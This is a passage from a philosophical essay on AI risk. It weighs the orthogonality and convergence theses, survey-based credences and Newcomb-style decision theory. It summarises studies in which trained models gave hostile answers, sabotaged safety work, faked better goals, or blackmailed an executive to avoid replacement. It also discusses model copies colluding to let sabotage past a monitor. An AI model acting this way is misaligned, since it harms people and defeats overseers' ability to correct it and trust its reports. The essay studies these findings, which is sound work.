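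This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a brilliant paperclip maximizer is likely because it is easy to imagine. But it doesn't show that an AI would stop pursuing paperclips once it saw that they were worthless. Many smokers agree that smoking isn't worth it and still smoke. The realist can reply that smokers are not fully rational and that a superintelligence would be. That reply expands "rational" to include acting on the best reasons, and it is unclear why being better at planning would lead an AI to do that.

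### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon think the usual case for AI risk changes the meaning of "intelligence" partway through. Its defenders mean general intelligence, a mind like ours but much better, when they predict that AI will escape human control. But they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end, when they claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If so, the conclusion does not follow from the premises.

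Müller and Cannon then apply each meaning of "intelligence" throughout the argument. A generally intelligent system could question and revise its goals, as people do, which casts doubt on the orthogonality thesis. A merely instrumental system could not question its goal, but they doubt that it would be a threat. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any human, but a chess program has no information about the world beyond the board, and Müller and Cannon don't see how it would come to act there.

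Dung responds to the first half that the ability to reconsider a goal doesn't give an AI a motive to change it. A superintelligent paperclip maximizer could consider whether to value something else. But it would judge by its present goal that the change was a mistake, because it would make fewer paperclips if it stopped caring about them. Bostrom calls this incentive to keep one's present goals "goal-content integrity" and lists exceptions to it, none of which favors morality in general. For example, an agent might change its goals to win the trust of trading partners, or because it already wants to become compassionate.

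People do change their deepest goals, so Dung has to explain why a machine would differ. He suggests that a machine's final goal may be more like hunger or the need for air, which people don't reason themselves out of. This is not very convincing, because hunger strikers show that people can refuse to act on a drive they still have. His stronger suggestion is that the process that gives an AI its goals may be separate from the process that makes it intelligent, even if the two are intertwined in humans.

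The second half of Müller and Cannon's dilemma underestimates instrumental intelligence. A system with a goal in the wider world, such as maximizing a company's profits, needs a model of markets, laws and people from the beginning. That model could include the fact that people reflect on their goals, and the system could use this fact in its plans without reflecting on its own goals. If such a system could plan well enough to escape control, the risk argument could use the instrumental sense of intelligence in both premises and be valid.

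### Would a machine have to learn its goals?

Steve Petersen makes a more ambitious argument in *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016). He starts by pointing out that even "maximize paperclips" is far too vague to program. Someone would have to decide whether staples count, whether a paperclip 20 nanometers long counts, and whether something still counts as a paperclip when no paper or people remain. A programmer could settle only a few of these questions in advance, so a superintelligence with a complex final goal would have to learn what its goal is.

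Petersen argues that a system can learn a final goal by correcting it against a standard of coherence, meaning how well all of the system's beliefs and aims fit together. This responds to a problem that Petersen traces to Hume. To learn something is to correct it against a standard. If a system corrects its goal against a further standard, then meeting that standard was its real goal all along. If it has no further standard, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. Coherence avoids this problem because it is too formal to be a goal in itself, but it can still rule goals out. For example, a system that finds that its goal both requires and forbids tiny paperclips has to give something up. On this account, learning a goal is a kind of reasoning about goals, and that reasoning can include ethics.

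Petersen next argues that a coherent plan requires a kind of cooperation with one's future selves. He borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, in which Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anesthetic, but she knows that when the day arrives she will care and cancel. To carry out her plan she would have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, and her Tuesday self would know about them. She looks less like one agent with an odd preference than like two agents in conflict. A future self with very different final goals is arguably another agent, so an agent that reasons coherently about its own future would already be learning to take account of others.

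Petersen claims only that ethical superintelligence is more probable than Bostrom allows. He doesn't accept the stronger Kantian claim that coherence alone makes an agent ethical, and he cites an objection by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thought there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula whose aim was to maximize suffering. The same objection threatens Petersen's own argument. Coherence may require a system to settle whether staples are paperclips, but it doesn't obviously require the system to care whether people survive. An agent can also cooperate with its future selves because they will carry on its projects, but that gives it no reason to cooperate with anyone who won't. The argument also doesn't apply to a system whose final goal is simple enough to program directly, such as calculating digits of pi.

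The philosopher Nick Land rejects the orthogonality thesis in *Against Orthogonality* (2013) without appealing to moral truth or internalism. He argues that the aims Bostrom treats as means, such as survival and self-improvement, are the only ones an advanced intelligence ultimately serves. He also argues that a system devoted to making itself more intelligent will outcompete any system devoted to something else. If he is right, paperclip maximizers will lose, but people will be no better off, because the winner will have no more use for them than a paperclip maximizer would. However, his argument doesn't rule out a system that improves itself first and makes paperclips later. Once it had defeated its rivals, it could switch to paperclips with no rivals left to outcompete it.

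### Possible minds and likely ones

Most of these arguments concern which minds could exist, but the risk argument also depends on which ones people are likely to build. If 999 in every 1,000 superintelligences that developers might realistically build were good, the orthogonality thesis would still be true, but the danger from bad goals would be small. The danger could be large if convergence failed for every design developers actually use, even if some other path to superintelligence reliably produced good ones.

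Bostrom says in a note that the orthogonality thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal, good or bad. He thinks simple goals would be easier to create than humanlike values, which is a reason for concern. But he also says that familiar motives are more likely in an AI made by copying a human brain in detail. Such an AI might inherit the values of the person copied, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them.

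The philosopher Peter Railton gives another reason to expect moral AI by default. According to Dung, Railton thinks that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. In support, Railton cites evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, developers who trained a system to be generally intelligent would tend to make it morally responsive too, and it would be hard to remove its moral responsiveness without damaging its intelligence. This would not refute the orthogonality thesis, but it would greatly reduce the risk.

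Dung answers that Railton's evidence is about moral ability, and that ability does not guarantee motivation. That may be too quick, since being responsive to suffering could include being moved by it. Whether a machine with moral ability would also have moral motivation depends on how training works, and philosophers' views on the definition of moral judgment will not settle that.

Dung's own evidence from training concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system repeatedly tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a numerical reward. Developers can choose almost any reward and train a system to become excellent at getting it. Systems that play video games have sometimes learned to collect points by moving in circles forever. In such cases, skill and goals seem independent. But Dung leaves open whether only some rewards, and so perhaps only some goals, would produce the broad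 abilities of a superintelligence. He also notes that the argument may not extend to systems trained in other ways.

### Experiments on trained models

Language models allow a more direct test, because they can discuss ethics fluently and their developers can retrain them. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied computer code with security holes and didn't mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model then gave answers hostile to human interests about 20% of the time, and some of these recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original model gave no hostile answers to the same questions.

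The model did not become broadly hostile when the users in its training examples asked for the insecure code for a computer security class. The version of the study that *Nature* published in 2026 reports hostile answers in up to half of cases for some models.

In that experiment, the researchers chose the bad training data themselves. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) used a setup closer to ordinary development in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had used in real training. The model learned to cheat. It also began to sabotage work on AI safety and to pretend to have better goals than it acted on, though nobody had trained it to do either. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating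 was acceptable, most of this other misbehavior disappeared.

Another Anthropic study, *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright et al., 2025), bears on the link between judgment and motivation. It gave 16 models access to the email of fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical but attempted it anyway. The researchers had deliberately left few other ways to avoid replacement, and at the time they knew of no such case in real use.

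An internalist can say that these models made no genuine moral judgment, or that they had a moral motive but a stronger one outweighed it. Both descriptions fit the behavior, and the executive is no safer under either. The experiments are fairly strong evidence against the idea that a system able to explain why an act is wrong will therefore refrain from it. They also suggest that bad goals are a realistic result of training, not just a logical possibility, although they show that modest changes to training can prevent much of the harm.

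These experiments are weaker evidence about final goals. A model that gives hostile answers a fifth of the time may have no stable aim. It may be imitating villains from its training data, and the reasoning it writes down may not reflect what produces its behavior. The convergence thesis is also about more capable systems, so its defenders can say that moral knowledge takes hold only in a mind much more capable than any of the models tested. A better test would give the same bad goal to a series of increasingly capable models, let each reason about ethics at length, and record whether the more capable ones abandoned the goal more often.

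## What credence follows if the survey shares are put into the argument?

The convergence argument has five premises, and the PhilPapers surveys asked about two of them, moral realism and motivational internalism. If we treat a share of philosophers as a credence for now, we need the share who hold both views. An essay on LessWrong, a web forum where many people discuss AI risk, tried to find that share in the 2009 answers. *How many philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis?* estimates that 66% do. Nobody had asked philosophers about the thesis, which was only named in 2012, so the author inferred their opinions from their answers to other questions.

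### The 66% estimate

The essay argues that moral realism and internalism together amount to the convergence thesis, which it calls the "heterogonality thesis". It therefore counts everyone who does not hold both views as accepting orthogonality.

To count these people, the author wrote a short program that downloaded the answers of respondents who had made them public. It used three questions, on moral realism, moral motivation and cognitivism, and excluded anyone who answered "Other" to any of them. It counted a philosopher as rejecting orthogonality only if she chose realism, cognitivism and internalism. About 34% of the remaining respondents chose all three, and 66% did not.

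The author first published the result as 66.42512077294685%, which is 275 divided by 414, so the program probably counted only 414 of the 3,226 people who took the survey. With a sample of that size, chance alone could move the result four or five percentage points either way. The sample also wasn't random, because it included only people who had agreed to publish their answers and had taken a side on all three questions. The program did not check whether they were faculty members.

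Readers of the essay raised objections that matter more than the sample. One was that even if realism and internalism together imply convergence, a philosopher who rejects one of them may still reject orthogonality for some other reason. A commenter gave the example of Nick Land, who expects advanced intelligence to serve survival and self-improvement, not morality. The program would count someone like him as a supporter of orthogonality, which makes 66% too high.

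Other objections suggest that 66% is too low. A philosopher can accept both moral realism and internalism and still accept orthogonality, because a powerful system could fail to discover or believe the objectively correct morality. Many respondents also probably had humans in mind when they answered the question about motivation. The program would have counted one commenter as rejecting orthogonality because they were inclined toward realism and considered internalism true of almost all humans, even though they accepted orthogonality for AI.

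The same commenter pointed out that philosophers' views may not be consistent. Someone who accepts two premises may reject a conclusion that follows from them, perhaps because she has never considered them together. Her answers about the premises then don't show whether she would accept the conclusion.

It is also unclear what the 66% are supposed to accept. Another commenter observed that "orthogonality" can suggest that an agent's intelligence provides no information about its goals, but people usually mean only that an intelligent agent could have any computationally manageable goal. A philosopher might accept this weaker claim, and so reject convergence, but still think that intelligent agents tend to have better goals. She would then have some reason to expect less danger.

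The author called the main objections "correct and important" and said that the true figure might be anything from 50% to 80%. In partial defense against the first objection, the author argued that people who think all intelligent agents would end up with the same motivations would mostly regard those motivations as morality, and so would usually be realists and internalists after all. That is plausible for many philosophers, though not for Land. No calculation supports the 50% to 80% range. A better count could narrow it, but no count of these answers can show how many respondents meant them to apply to machines.

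### How many philosophers hold both views?

The 2020 survey is more recent and had a broader target population. Dropping the "Other" answers, as the essay did, leaves 1,067 moral realists and 449 anti-realists (70.4% realist), and 586 internalists and 562 externalists about moral motivation (51.0% internalist).

These two percentages do not determine how many people hold both views. In a group of 1,000 philosophers with these percentages, 704 would be realists and 510 would be internalists. If the two views are independent, meaning that realists are as likely as other philosophers to be internalists, then 51.0% of the 704 realists are also internalists. That is about 359 people, or 35.9% of the whole group.

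The overlap could be anywhere from 21.4% to 51.0%. It is largest if all 510 internalists are also realists. At least 214 people must be in both groups, because the 704 realists and 510 internalists add up to 1,214 and there are only 1,000 people.

Even these bounds depend on dropping the "Other" answers and treating the remaining respondents as a single group, though 1,516 people took a side on realism and only 1,148 did on motivation. Among all 1,785 respondents, the realists and internalists add up to 1,653, so the number who hold both views could be anywhere from zero to 586 (32.8%), though zero is implausible. If the undecided count as not accepting a premise, and the two views are again assumed to be independent, the share who hold both falls from 35.9% to about 20% (59.8% × 32.8%).

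Realism and internalism are in tension, so fewer people should hold both than independence implies. The 2009 answers fit this. PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations*, which covers the 931 faculty members in the target group, gives a correlation of 0.194 between realism and externalism. If the same correlation held among those who took sides in 2020, about 31.5% of them would hold both realism and internalism. About 45% of realists would be internalists, compared with about 66% of anti-realists.

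The conversion is approximate because it treats each answer as a yes or no, but it suggests that the true overlap is much closer to 35.9% than to either bound. The 2020 results also support this. The strongest correlation, positive or negative, that PhilPapers lists between internalism and any other philosophical view in that survey is 0.22. So whatever internalism's correlation with realism was, the overlap should be between about 31% and 41%.

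An exact figure would require each person's answers to both questions, but Greyson Jenkins's dataset *PhilPapers Survey 2020* gives only the percentages for each question. The LessWrong essay's 34% seems to be the only published count of individuals who hold both views. It is close to the estimates from the 2009 faculty results, which are 36% if the views are independent and about 32% if their correlation is included.

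With any of these figures for the overlap, a majority of the philosophers who took sides accept realism and a bare majority accept internalism, but about one in three accept both. A writer who checked the premises one at a time could therefore report that philosophers support each of them, even though most do not accept both.

The word "realism" adds more uncertainty because philosophers use it to mean different things. The more detailed 2020 question about morality separates realists from constructivists. Among respondents who chose a single option, 64% chose one of the two plainly realist ones. Using that figure instead of 70.4% lowers the overlap from 35.9% to 32.5%, assuming independence. The correlation changes the overlap by about as much.

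### Adding the missing premises

Someone who used 35.9% as her credence in the convergence thesis would be assuming that the other three premises are certain. No survey has asked philosophers about these, so the credences below are invented to show how the calculation works:

- 0.9 that a superintelligence would learn the moral truths, if there are any. This is high because people presumably know some of them already.
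- 0.3 that internalism covers every possible agent, if some form of it is true. Many internalists hold only the conditional kind, which a machine might escape.
- 0.3 that the moral motivation, if there is any, outweighs the agent's other goals. Most forms of internalism imply only that it exists.

Multiplying these by the survey share gives a credence of 0.359 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.03. The other three factors reduce the credence to less than a tenth of the survey share.

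The table applies several credences to the invented risk used earlier, 10% if the convergence thesis is false and zero if it is true.

| Assumption | Credence in convergence | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible overlap between realists and internalists | 0.510 | 4.9% |
| Realism and internalism independent | 0.359 | 6.4% |
| Same correlation as in 2009 | 0.315 | 6.9% |
| Smallest possible overlap | 0.214 | 7.9% |
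| Independent, with the three invented credences added | 0.029 | 9.7% |

Using the survey share alone cuts the risk by more than a third, but adding the extra premises shrinks that cut to about a thirtieth. The invented credences also make the exact survey result almost irrelevant, since moving from the smallest possible overlap to the largest lowers the risk only from 9.8% to 9.6%. Even if every philosopher were both a realist and an internalist, the credence would rise only to 0.081, and the risk would still be 9.2%.

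A reader who gave each of the last two premises 0.9 instead of 0.3 would have a credence of 0.26 in convergence and would estimate the risk at 7.4%. A defender of convergence could argue for a higher credence because the premises are connected. If moral judgments about independent facts can motivate people by themselves, the best explanation might be something about reason in general, which would apply to machines as well. The credence that internalism covers all agents should therefore be conditional on both realism and internalism being true, and for some readers it will be well above 0.3.

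The 0.03 is also only a credence that this particular argument succeeds. The convergence thesis could be true for another reason, which is the essay's one-way problem again. If a reader gave the thesis a 0.1 chance (another invented number) of being true even if this argument fails, her total credence would be about 0.13 and her risk estimate about 8.7%. Most of her credence would then come from the 0.1, which isn't based on the survey.

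The 10% in the table is the risk *if* convergence is false. Most published estimates are of the overall risk, and may already reflect the chance that advanced AI would turn out to be good. Carlsmith's estimate of above 10%, for example, combines his probabilities for all of his premises. Lowering it further because of the convergence thesis might count the same reason for optimism twice.

### The question about practical reason

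Another question in the 2020 survey, on whether practical reason (reasoning about what to do) is Aristotelian, Humean or Kantian, may bear more directly on the argument. Unlike the questions on realism and motivation, it went only to a random sixth of respondents and to volunteers. Of the roughly 890 people who answered, 38.7% accepted or leaned toward the Aristotelian view, 30.6% the Humean view and 18.9% the Kantian view.

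A brilliant paperclip maximizer need not be making any mistake in its reasoning on the Humean view, but it must be on the Kantian view, because a fully rational agent would be moral. The Kantian view comes much closer to the convergence thesis than realism or internalism does, because it is about rational agents in general. The earlier calculation may leave out some Kantians, namely constructivists who think that morality comes from what any rational agent must accept. They might call themselves anti-realists and still expect a perfectly rational machine to be good.

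Using the Kantian share as the credence in convergence would lower the 10% risk to 8.1%. The Kantian share should replace the share who hold realism and internalism, not be multiplied by it, because the answers are correlated. In 2020, moral realism had a correlation of −0.40 with the Humean view, about twice as strong as its correlation with externalism in 2009.

Aristotelians are the largest group and the hardest to interpret. They usually connect good practical reasoning with living well as the kind of creature one is. For a human, that may include being just and kind. It is unclear what living well would include for a machine, which has no human nature and perhaps no relevant nature at all. An Aristotelian could therefore think that a cruel person reasons badly and have no opinion about a paperclip maximizer. If all Aristotelians counted as supporters of convergence along with the Kantians,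 supporters would make up about 50%, even leaving out people who endorsed more than one view, and the risk would fall to 5%. Most of the difference between 8.1% and 5% therefore depends on how Aristotelians would apply their view to machines, a question the survey did not include.

Even the Kantian answer is about what reason requires, not what a very capable system would do. A Kantian can agree with Bostrom that skill at prediction and planning is different from rationality, and expect a superintelligence to have only the skill. She would then think the paperclip maximizer was both irrational and dangerous. Applying the Kantian share to AI therefore requires another credence, in the claim that a superintelligence would be rational in Kant's sense. If that credence were 0.3, again an invented number, the credence in convergence would be about 0.06 and the risk 9.4%.

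## Which claims about AI risk depend on Newcomb's problem?

Few people will ever face a predictor like the one in Newcomb's problem, but an AI might, because a developer can run an exact copy of it to see what it will do. Copies of an AI may also have to deal with each other, and then each copy's choice is strong evidence of what the other will choose. Some claims about AI risk depend on how an AI should choose in these situations, and others depend on how it would choose, but the central argument depends on neither.

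### Evidential, causal and functional decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) values each option at what the people who choose it receive on average. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) write the value of an act A as the sum, over all outcomes O, of P(O | A) × V(O), where P(O | A) is the probability of the outcome given that the chooser does A, and V(O) is how good the outcome is. With a 99% reliable predictor, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking two is worth $11,000. EDT therefore favors one box, because taking it is strong evidence that the million is there.

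Causal decision theory (CDT) replaces P(O | A) with the probability that O would happen if the chooser were to do A. Her choice can't change the probability that the million is already in the opaque box, so taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher, whatever that probability is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017, which treats a choice as the output of a procedure. Two calculators given the same sum show the same answer, although neither affects the other. Under FDT, a chooser should ask which output of her decision procedure would have the best results, counting every place where that procedure runs. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor presumably made its forecast by modeling her procedure, so its output determines both the forecast and her choice, and she should take one box.

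EDT and FDT can still disagree. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its Claude models includes a case in which a perfect predictor may send an agent a letter demanding $100 million. A scandal would cost $150 million. The predictor sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. Under EDT the agent pays, since paying is evidence that there is no scandal. Under CDT and FDT it refuses, because paying can't prevent a scandal and an agent that would refuse never receives the letter when there is no scandal.

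The PhilPapers question therefore records which choice philosophers favor, but not which decision theory they hold. A philosopher who takes one box may hold EDT, FDT or one of several other views. She may even hold CDT. The philosophers Huw Price and Yang Liu argue that on one conception of causation, taking one box causes the million to be there. We therefore can't count every one-boxer as a supporter of an argument about AI that depends on EDT in particular.

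### If two-boxers are rational, why aren't they rich?

In *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a book of essays with the same title, Jack Spencer describes how two-boxers answer the point that one-boxers end up rich. They reply that the two groups had different opportunities. One-boxers nearly always chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while two-boxers nearly always chose between nothing and $1,000. Among people whose boxes held the same amounts, two-boxers always end up $1,000 richer.

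Arif Ahmed, who edited the book, accepts that a fair comparison needs equal opportunities but measures them differently. He says a chooser has an opportunity if her confidence in getting the prize varies with what she intends to do. By that standard all the choosers have the same opportunities, and the one-boxers are richer on average. Spencer objects that we could then improve poor people's opportunities just by deluding them into thinking that hard work will make them rich.

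CDT has more trouble with a case that Spencer calls Frustrating Boxes. An envelope contains $40. The predictor puts $100 in box B if it expects the chooser to take box A, and in A if it expects her to take B. If it expects her to take the envelope, it flips a coin to decide which box gets the money. Under CDT, a chooser who thinks the $100 is equally likely to be in either box should value each box at $50 and take one of them instead of the envelope. But people who take a box almost always get nothing, while people who take the envelope always get $40. The causalist can't blame unequal opportunities this time, because the choosers' opportunities were the same on either measure.

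Neither side has persuaded the other since Robert Nozick introduced the problem to philosophers in 1969. He reported that almost everyone found the answer obvious, but that they split almost evenly on what it was, and each half thought the other was "just being silly".

### Four claims about AI

The table separates the premise that one-boxing is rational from the premise that AI systems reason as one-boxers do. A claim might depend on either or both, but a survey of philosophers is relevant only to the first.

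| Claim | Needs one-boxing to be rational? | Needs AIs to reason like one-boxers? |
|---|---|---|
| AI with bad goals would seek power | No | No |
| Advanced agents would abandon CDT | Only in one version | Yes, at least in part |
| Copies of an AI would cooperate without communicating | No | Yes, unless they share a goal |
| Agents have reason to cooperate with distant agents who reason alike | Yes | No |

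The basic argument from bad goals to a loss of control doesn't depend on Newcomb's problem. Evidential and causal decision theory differ only where an act is evidence of something it doesn't cause, and the argument has no step like that. For example, if a paperclip maximizer seized a steelworks, this would both cause there to be more paperclips and be evidence that there will be more. The estimate of this risk should therefore stay the same even if every philosopher in the survey had taken one box.

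The claim that advanced agents would abandon CDT has two versions. In the first, an AI that follows CDT learns that a predictor will study it on Friday. On Thursday it can rewrite itself into a system that takes one box. The rewrite would cause the predictor to put the million in the box, so CDT itself favors rewriting, by about $979,000. This version doesn't depend on whether one-boxing is rational, but it applies only to predictions made after the rewrite. If the predictor had studied the AI on Wednesday, the AI would have no causal reason to change, so the argument doesn't show that it would become a full follower of EDT or FDT.

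The other version is that very capable agents will find the correct theory of choice, and that CDT is not it. This version does require CDT to be mistaken. It also assumes that very capable agents will be rational, which is doubtful. A Kantian needs the same assumption to expect a superintelligence to be moral. If two-boxing is rational, this version becomes an argument that advanced agents will keep CDT.

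The claim about copies concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players can cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. Defecting gets a player 1 point more whatever the other player does, so under CDT each should defect. Now suppose the other player is a copy that will make the same choice. A player who cooperates then gets 1 point and one who defects gets 0, so under both EDT and FDT the player should cooperate.

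EDT can recommend cooperating even if the copies match imperfectly. Suppose each makes the same choice as the other with probability *s*, and the opposite choice otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 2*s* − 1 on average and defecting is worth 2 − 2*s*, so EDT recommends cooperating when *s* is above 0.75. If a copy that fails to match always defects, the threshold drops to 0.5.

Cooperation of this kind matters for safety because developers may use one copy of a model to check the work of another. The monitor might let the other copy's sabotage through because it reasons that the copy would do the same for it. Anthropic mentions this risk, and adds that a disposition toward EDT might also make it easier for other agents to cooperate with the models. The danger depends on how the copies actually reason, whether or not that reasoning is correct. Copies may not need EDT to cooperate if they have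 the same goal. If two copies both aim to maximize the total number of paperclips, no matter who makes them, they are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each would help the other even if it followed CDT.

The claim about distant agents is different because it is about what agents have reason to do. Suppose two civilizations are too far apart ever to exchange a signal, but each could do something that the other values. If they reason alike, one civilization's decision to be generous is evidence that the other is generous too. Under EDT that may be a good reason to be generous, but under CDT it is no reason, because neither civilization can affect the other. The survey is therefore relevant to the claim that agents *ought* to cooperate like this, which requires CDT to be wrong, but a prediction that AI systems will behave this way needs evidence about AI systems.

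### What language models do

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and others published a set of test questions for language models, now called DTBench. It has 407 questions with correct answers, such as what CDT would imply in some situation, and 130 about which choice the model itself favors, according to the research organization Epoch AI. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and Anthropic says a second specialist checked them all. In the original study, models that answered more of the factual questions correctly also tended to favor EDT over CDT.

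Anthropic repeated the test on its recent models in 2026 and found the same pattern. Agreement with EDT also rose when a model used more computation on each question. However, the models may be following FDT, which usually gives the same answers as EDT. In 102 transcripts, Claude Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or a closely related theory implies. In 90 of them it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their answer. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT instead, and in 10 of those it chose the FDT answer. No expert checked its conclusions about what FDT implies, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model may have been responding partly to signs that it was being tested.

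These are answers to questions about decision theory, whereas Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The researchers then told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with most of the change occurring by 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of runs at a similarity score of 80%, but stopped cooperating at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

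In their written reasoning, the models mostly focused on their own payoff and seldom mentioned the total for both players, which suggests that kindness had little effect on their choices. As the score rose, they more often reasoned that similar players would make the same choice. One-boxers reason this way too, and the finding supports the claim that copies could cooperate without communicating.

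Other results from the same experiments make the behavior look less principled. Three models cooperated even when the instructions said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and the Gemini and Claude models responded to scores that were random noise. Some models cooperated less when the instructions described the same comparison in terms of differences rather than similarities. Cooperation was also much harder to get with more than two players, which matters if the worry is about hundreds of copies. Each setting was run only ten times, so the percentages are rough.

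The trend toward EDT may be a sign that intelligence leads to one-boxing, or it may come from the models' training text, since much of what people write online about decision theory comes from LessWrong, where one-boxing is popular. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports an informal check in which all the major models took one box, and lists the training text among its explanations. In another informal test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes under an ordinary prompt, but took one box when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers. If that result holds up, philosophers' opinions may affect how machines choose, whether or not the opinions are correct.

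Training can also make models favor CDT. Anthropic cites an argument that reinforcement learning does this because it selects actions that cause high reward. In a small experiment, researchers trained the model Kimi K2.6 on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself and scored each answer by how well it did against the model's other answers. Under that scoring, a defector never does worse than the group's average, so training strengthened defection. Afterwards, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory, even in abstract discussion. The researchers chose the setup to make the effect easy to produce, and its size in ordinary training is unknown. But the experiment shows that developers could change how their systems reason about copies, so the present trend toward one-boxing may not last.

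### People outside philosophy

The claim that agents have reason to cooperate with distant agents does depend on what is rational, and the survey results lean against it. In 2020, 39% of philosophers who gave an answer favored two-boxing and 31% favored one-boxing. Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, another decision theory researcher, collected the polls they could find of people outside philosophy, and most groups preferred one-boxing. The largest polls were the closest to even, and surveys of LessWrong readers were among the most lopsided.

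*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews the older results and adds two experiments:

| Group | Number of people | One box |
|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American* readers who wrote in, 1974 | 652 | 74% |
| MacCrimmon and Larson, 1979 | 19 | 89% |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 40 | 65% |
| First new experiment | 99 | 85% |
| Second new experiment | 92 | 34% |

The two new experiments used almost the same story, about a game show with a machine that predicts whether a contestant will turn down $1,000. The second experiment added a sentence explaining that the machine collects its information before the contestant arrives. It also asked people to work out the payoff when the machine is wrong, whereas the first had asked only about when it is right, and it recruited participants from a different website. Together, these changes turned a large majority for taking one box into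 a two-to-one majority for taking both.

The paper's explanation is that many one-boxers tacitly treat a very strong correlation as a causal link, and that thinking about a mistaken prediction stops them from doing so. That is plausible, though the design can't separate the effects of the three changes. Each experiment also excluded about 70% of its participants, mostly for failing attention and comprehension checks, so the results describe an unusually careful minority.

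The two-boxers in these experiments don't seem to be causal decision theorists either. A causal decision theorist would take both boxes, but if she woke up the next day with no memory of her choice, she should hope to learn that she had taken only one, because then she would almost certainly be rich. But in the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers said they would rather learn that they had taken the $1,000.

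These polls are therefore poor evidence that one-boxing is rational. An opinion that reverses when someone points out two of the four possible outcomes was probably not a considered view about evidence and causation. But the polls do count against the idea that philosophers who take both boxes are just repeating common sense about money that is already in a box, because most of the groups polled favored taking one.

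### When a small credence is enough

A person may not need to know which decision theory is right to decide what to do. MacAskill and colleagues argue that someone who is unsure should hedge. If much more is at stake under one theory than the other, she should usually do what the high-stakes theory favors, even if she thinks it is less likely to be true. One way to hedge is to multiply an option's value under each theory by her credence in that theory and add the results.

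In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is better by $979,000 according to EDT and worse by $1,000 according to CDT. If a reader has credence *c* in EDT and the rest in CDT, hedging favors one box when *c* × $979,000 is greater than (1 − *c*) × $1,000, so *c* must be above 1/980, or about 0.1%. She could take her credence from the survey, using the 31% who chose one box or the 44% among those who chose a side. Even if she divided either figure by a hundred, to allow for one-boxers who don't hold EDT and for philosophers' poor record of reaching agreement, hedging would still favor one box.

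The method doesn't always favor EDT. Suppose the transparent box contains $980,000 instead of $1,000. If the predictor is 99% accurate, both options are worth $990,000 under EDT, while taking both boxes is better by $980,000 under CDT. So even someone with 90% credence in EDT should take both boxes.

MacAskill and colleagues support hedging between EDT and CDT with a case about medicine. One box may contain a million doses of a cure, and a second box contains a stick of gum. Most people's intuition is to leave the gum. If the second box instead contains a million doses, and the gum is a bonus for taking only the first box, most people's intuition is to take both. Hedging yields both verdicts, while neither EDT nor CDT alone does. The researchers also mention their own study, in which people one-boxed more often when the stakes were higher for EDT.

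"The Evidentialist's Wager" mainly argues that, for an altruist, the stakes are nearly always higher under EDT than under CDT. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the boxes hold medicine instead of money. One box certainly contains one dose of a cure, and the other contains ten doses or none. If the predictor is 99% accurate, taking one box is better by 8.8 expected lives under EDT, and taking both is better by one life under CDT, so an altruist needs a credence of about 10% in EDT to favor one box. But the universe may contain many people who reason alike and face similar choices. An altruist's decision to take one box is evidence that these people will also do so and save more lives, which matters under EDT but not under CDT, because the decision doesn't cause theirs. If it makes each of them one percentage point more likely to take one box, then 1,025 such people are enough to make one-boxing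 right for an altruist with only a 1% credence in EDT. The same reasoning applies to FDT.

The Wager could apply to an AI that is not altruistic. A system that wants paperclips to exist anywhere in the universe cares about the paperclips its distant counterparts make, as an altruist cares about the lives their counterparts save. If the system hedged between decision theories, it might act on EDT while thinking CDT far more likely to be correct. But the Wager concerns what an uncertain agent should do, and an AI may not be uncertain about decision theory or may not hedge.

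Hedging makes sense only if a gain according to EDT can be compared with a gain according to CDT. Such comparisons are notoriously hard between moral theories, since there is no obvious way to decide how many lives saved would balance one broken promise. MacAskill and colleagues think decision theories are easier to compare. EDT and CDT use different probabilities but don't differ on how good an outcome is, so a life can have the same value in both calculations. This seems right for someone who already knows what she values.

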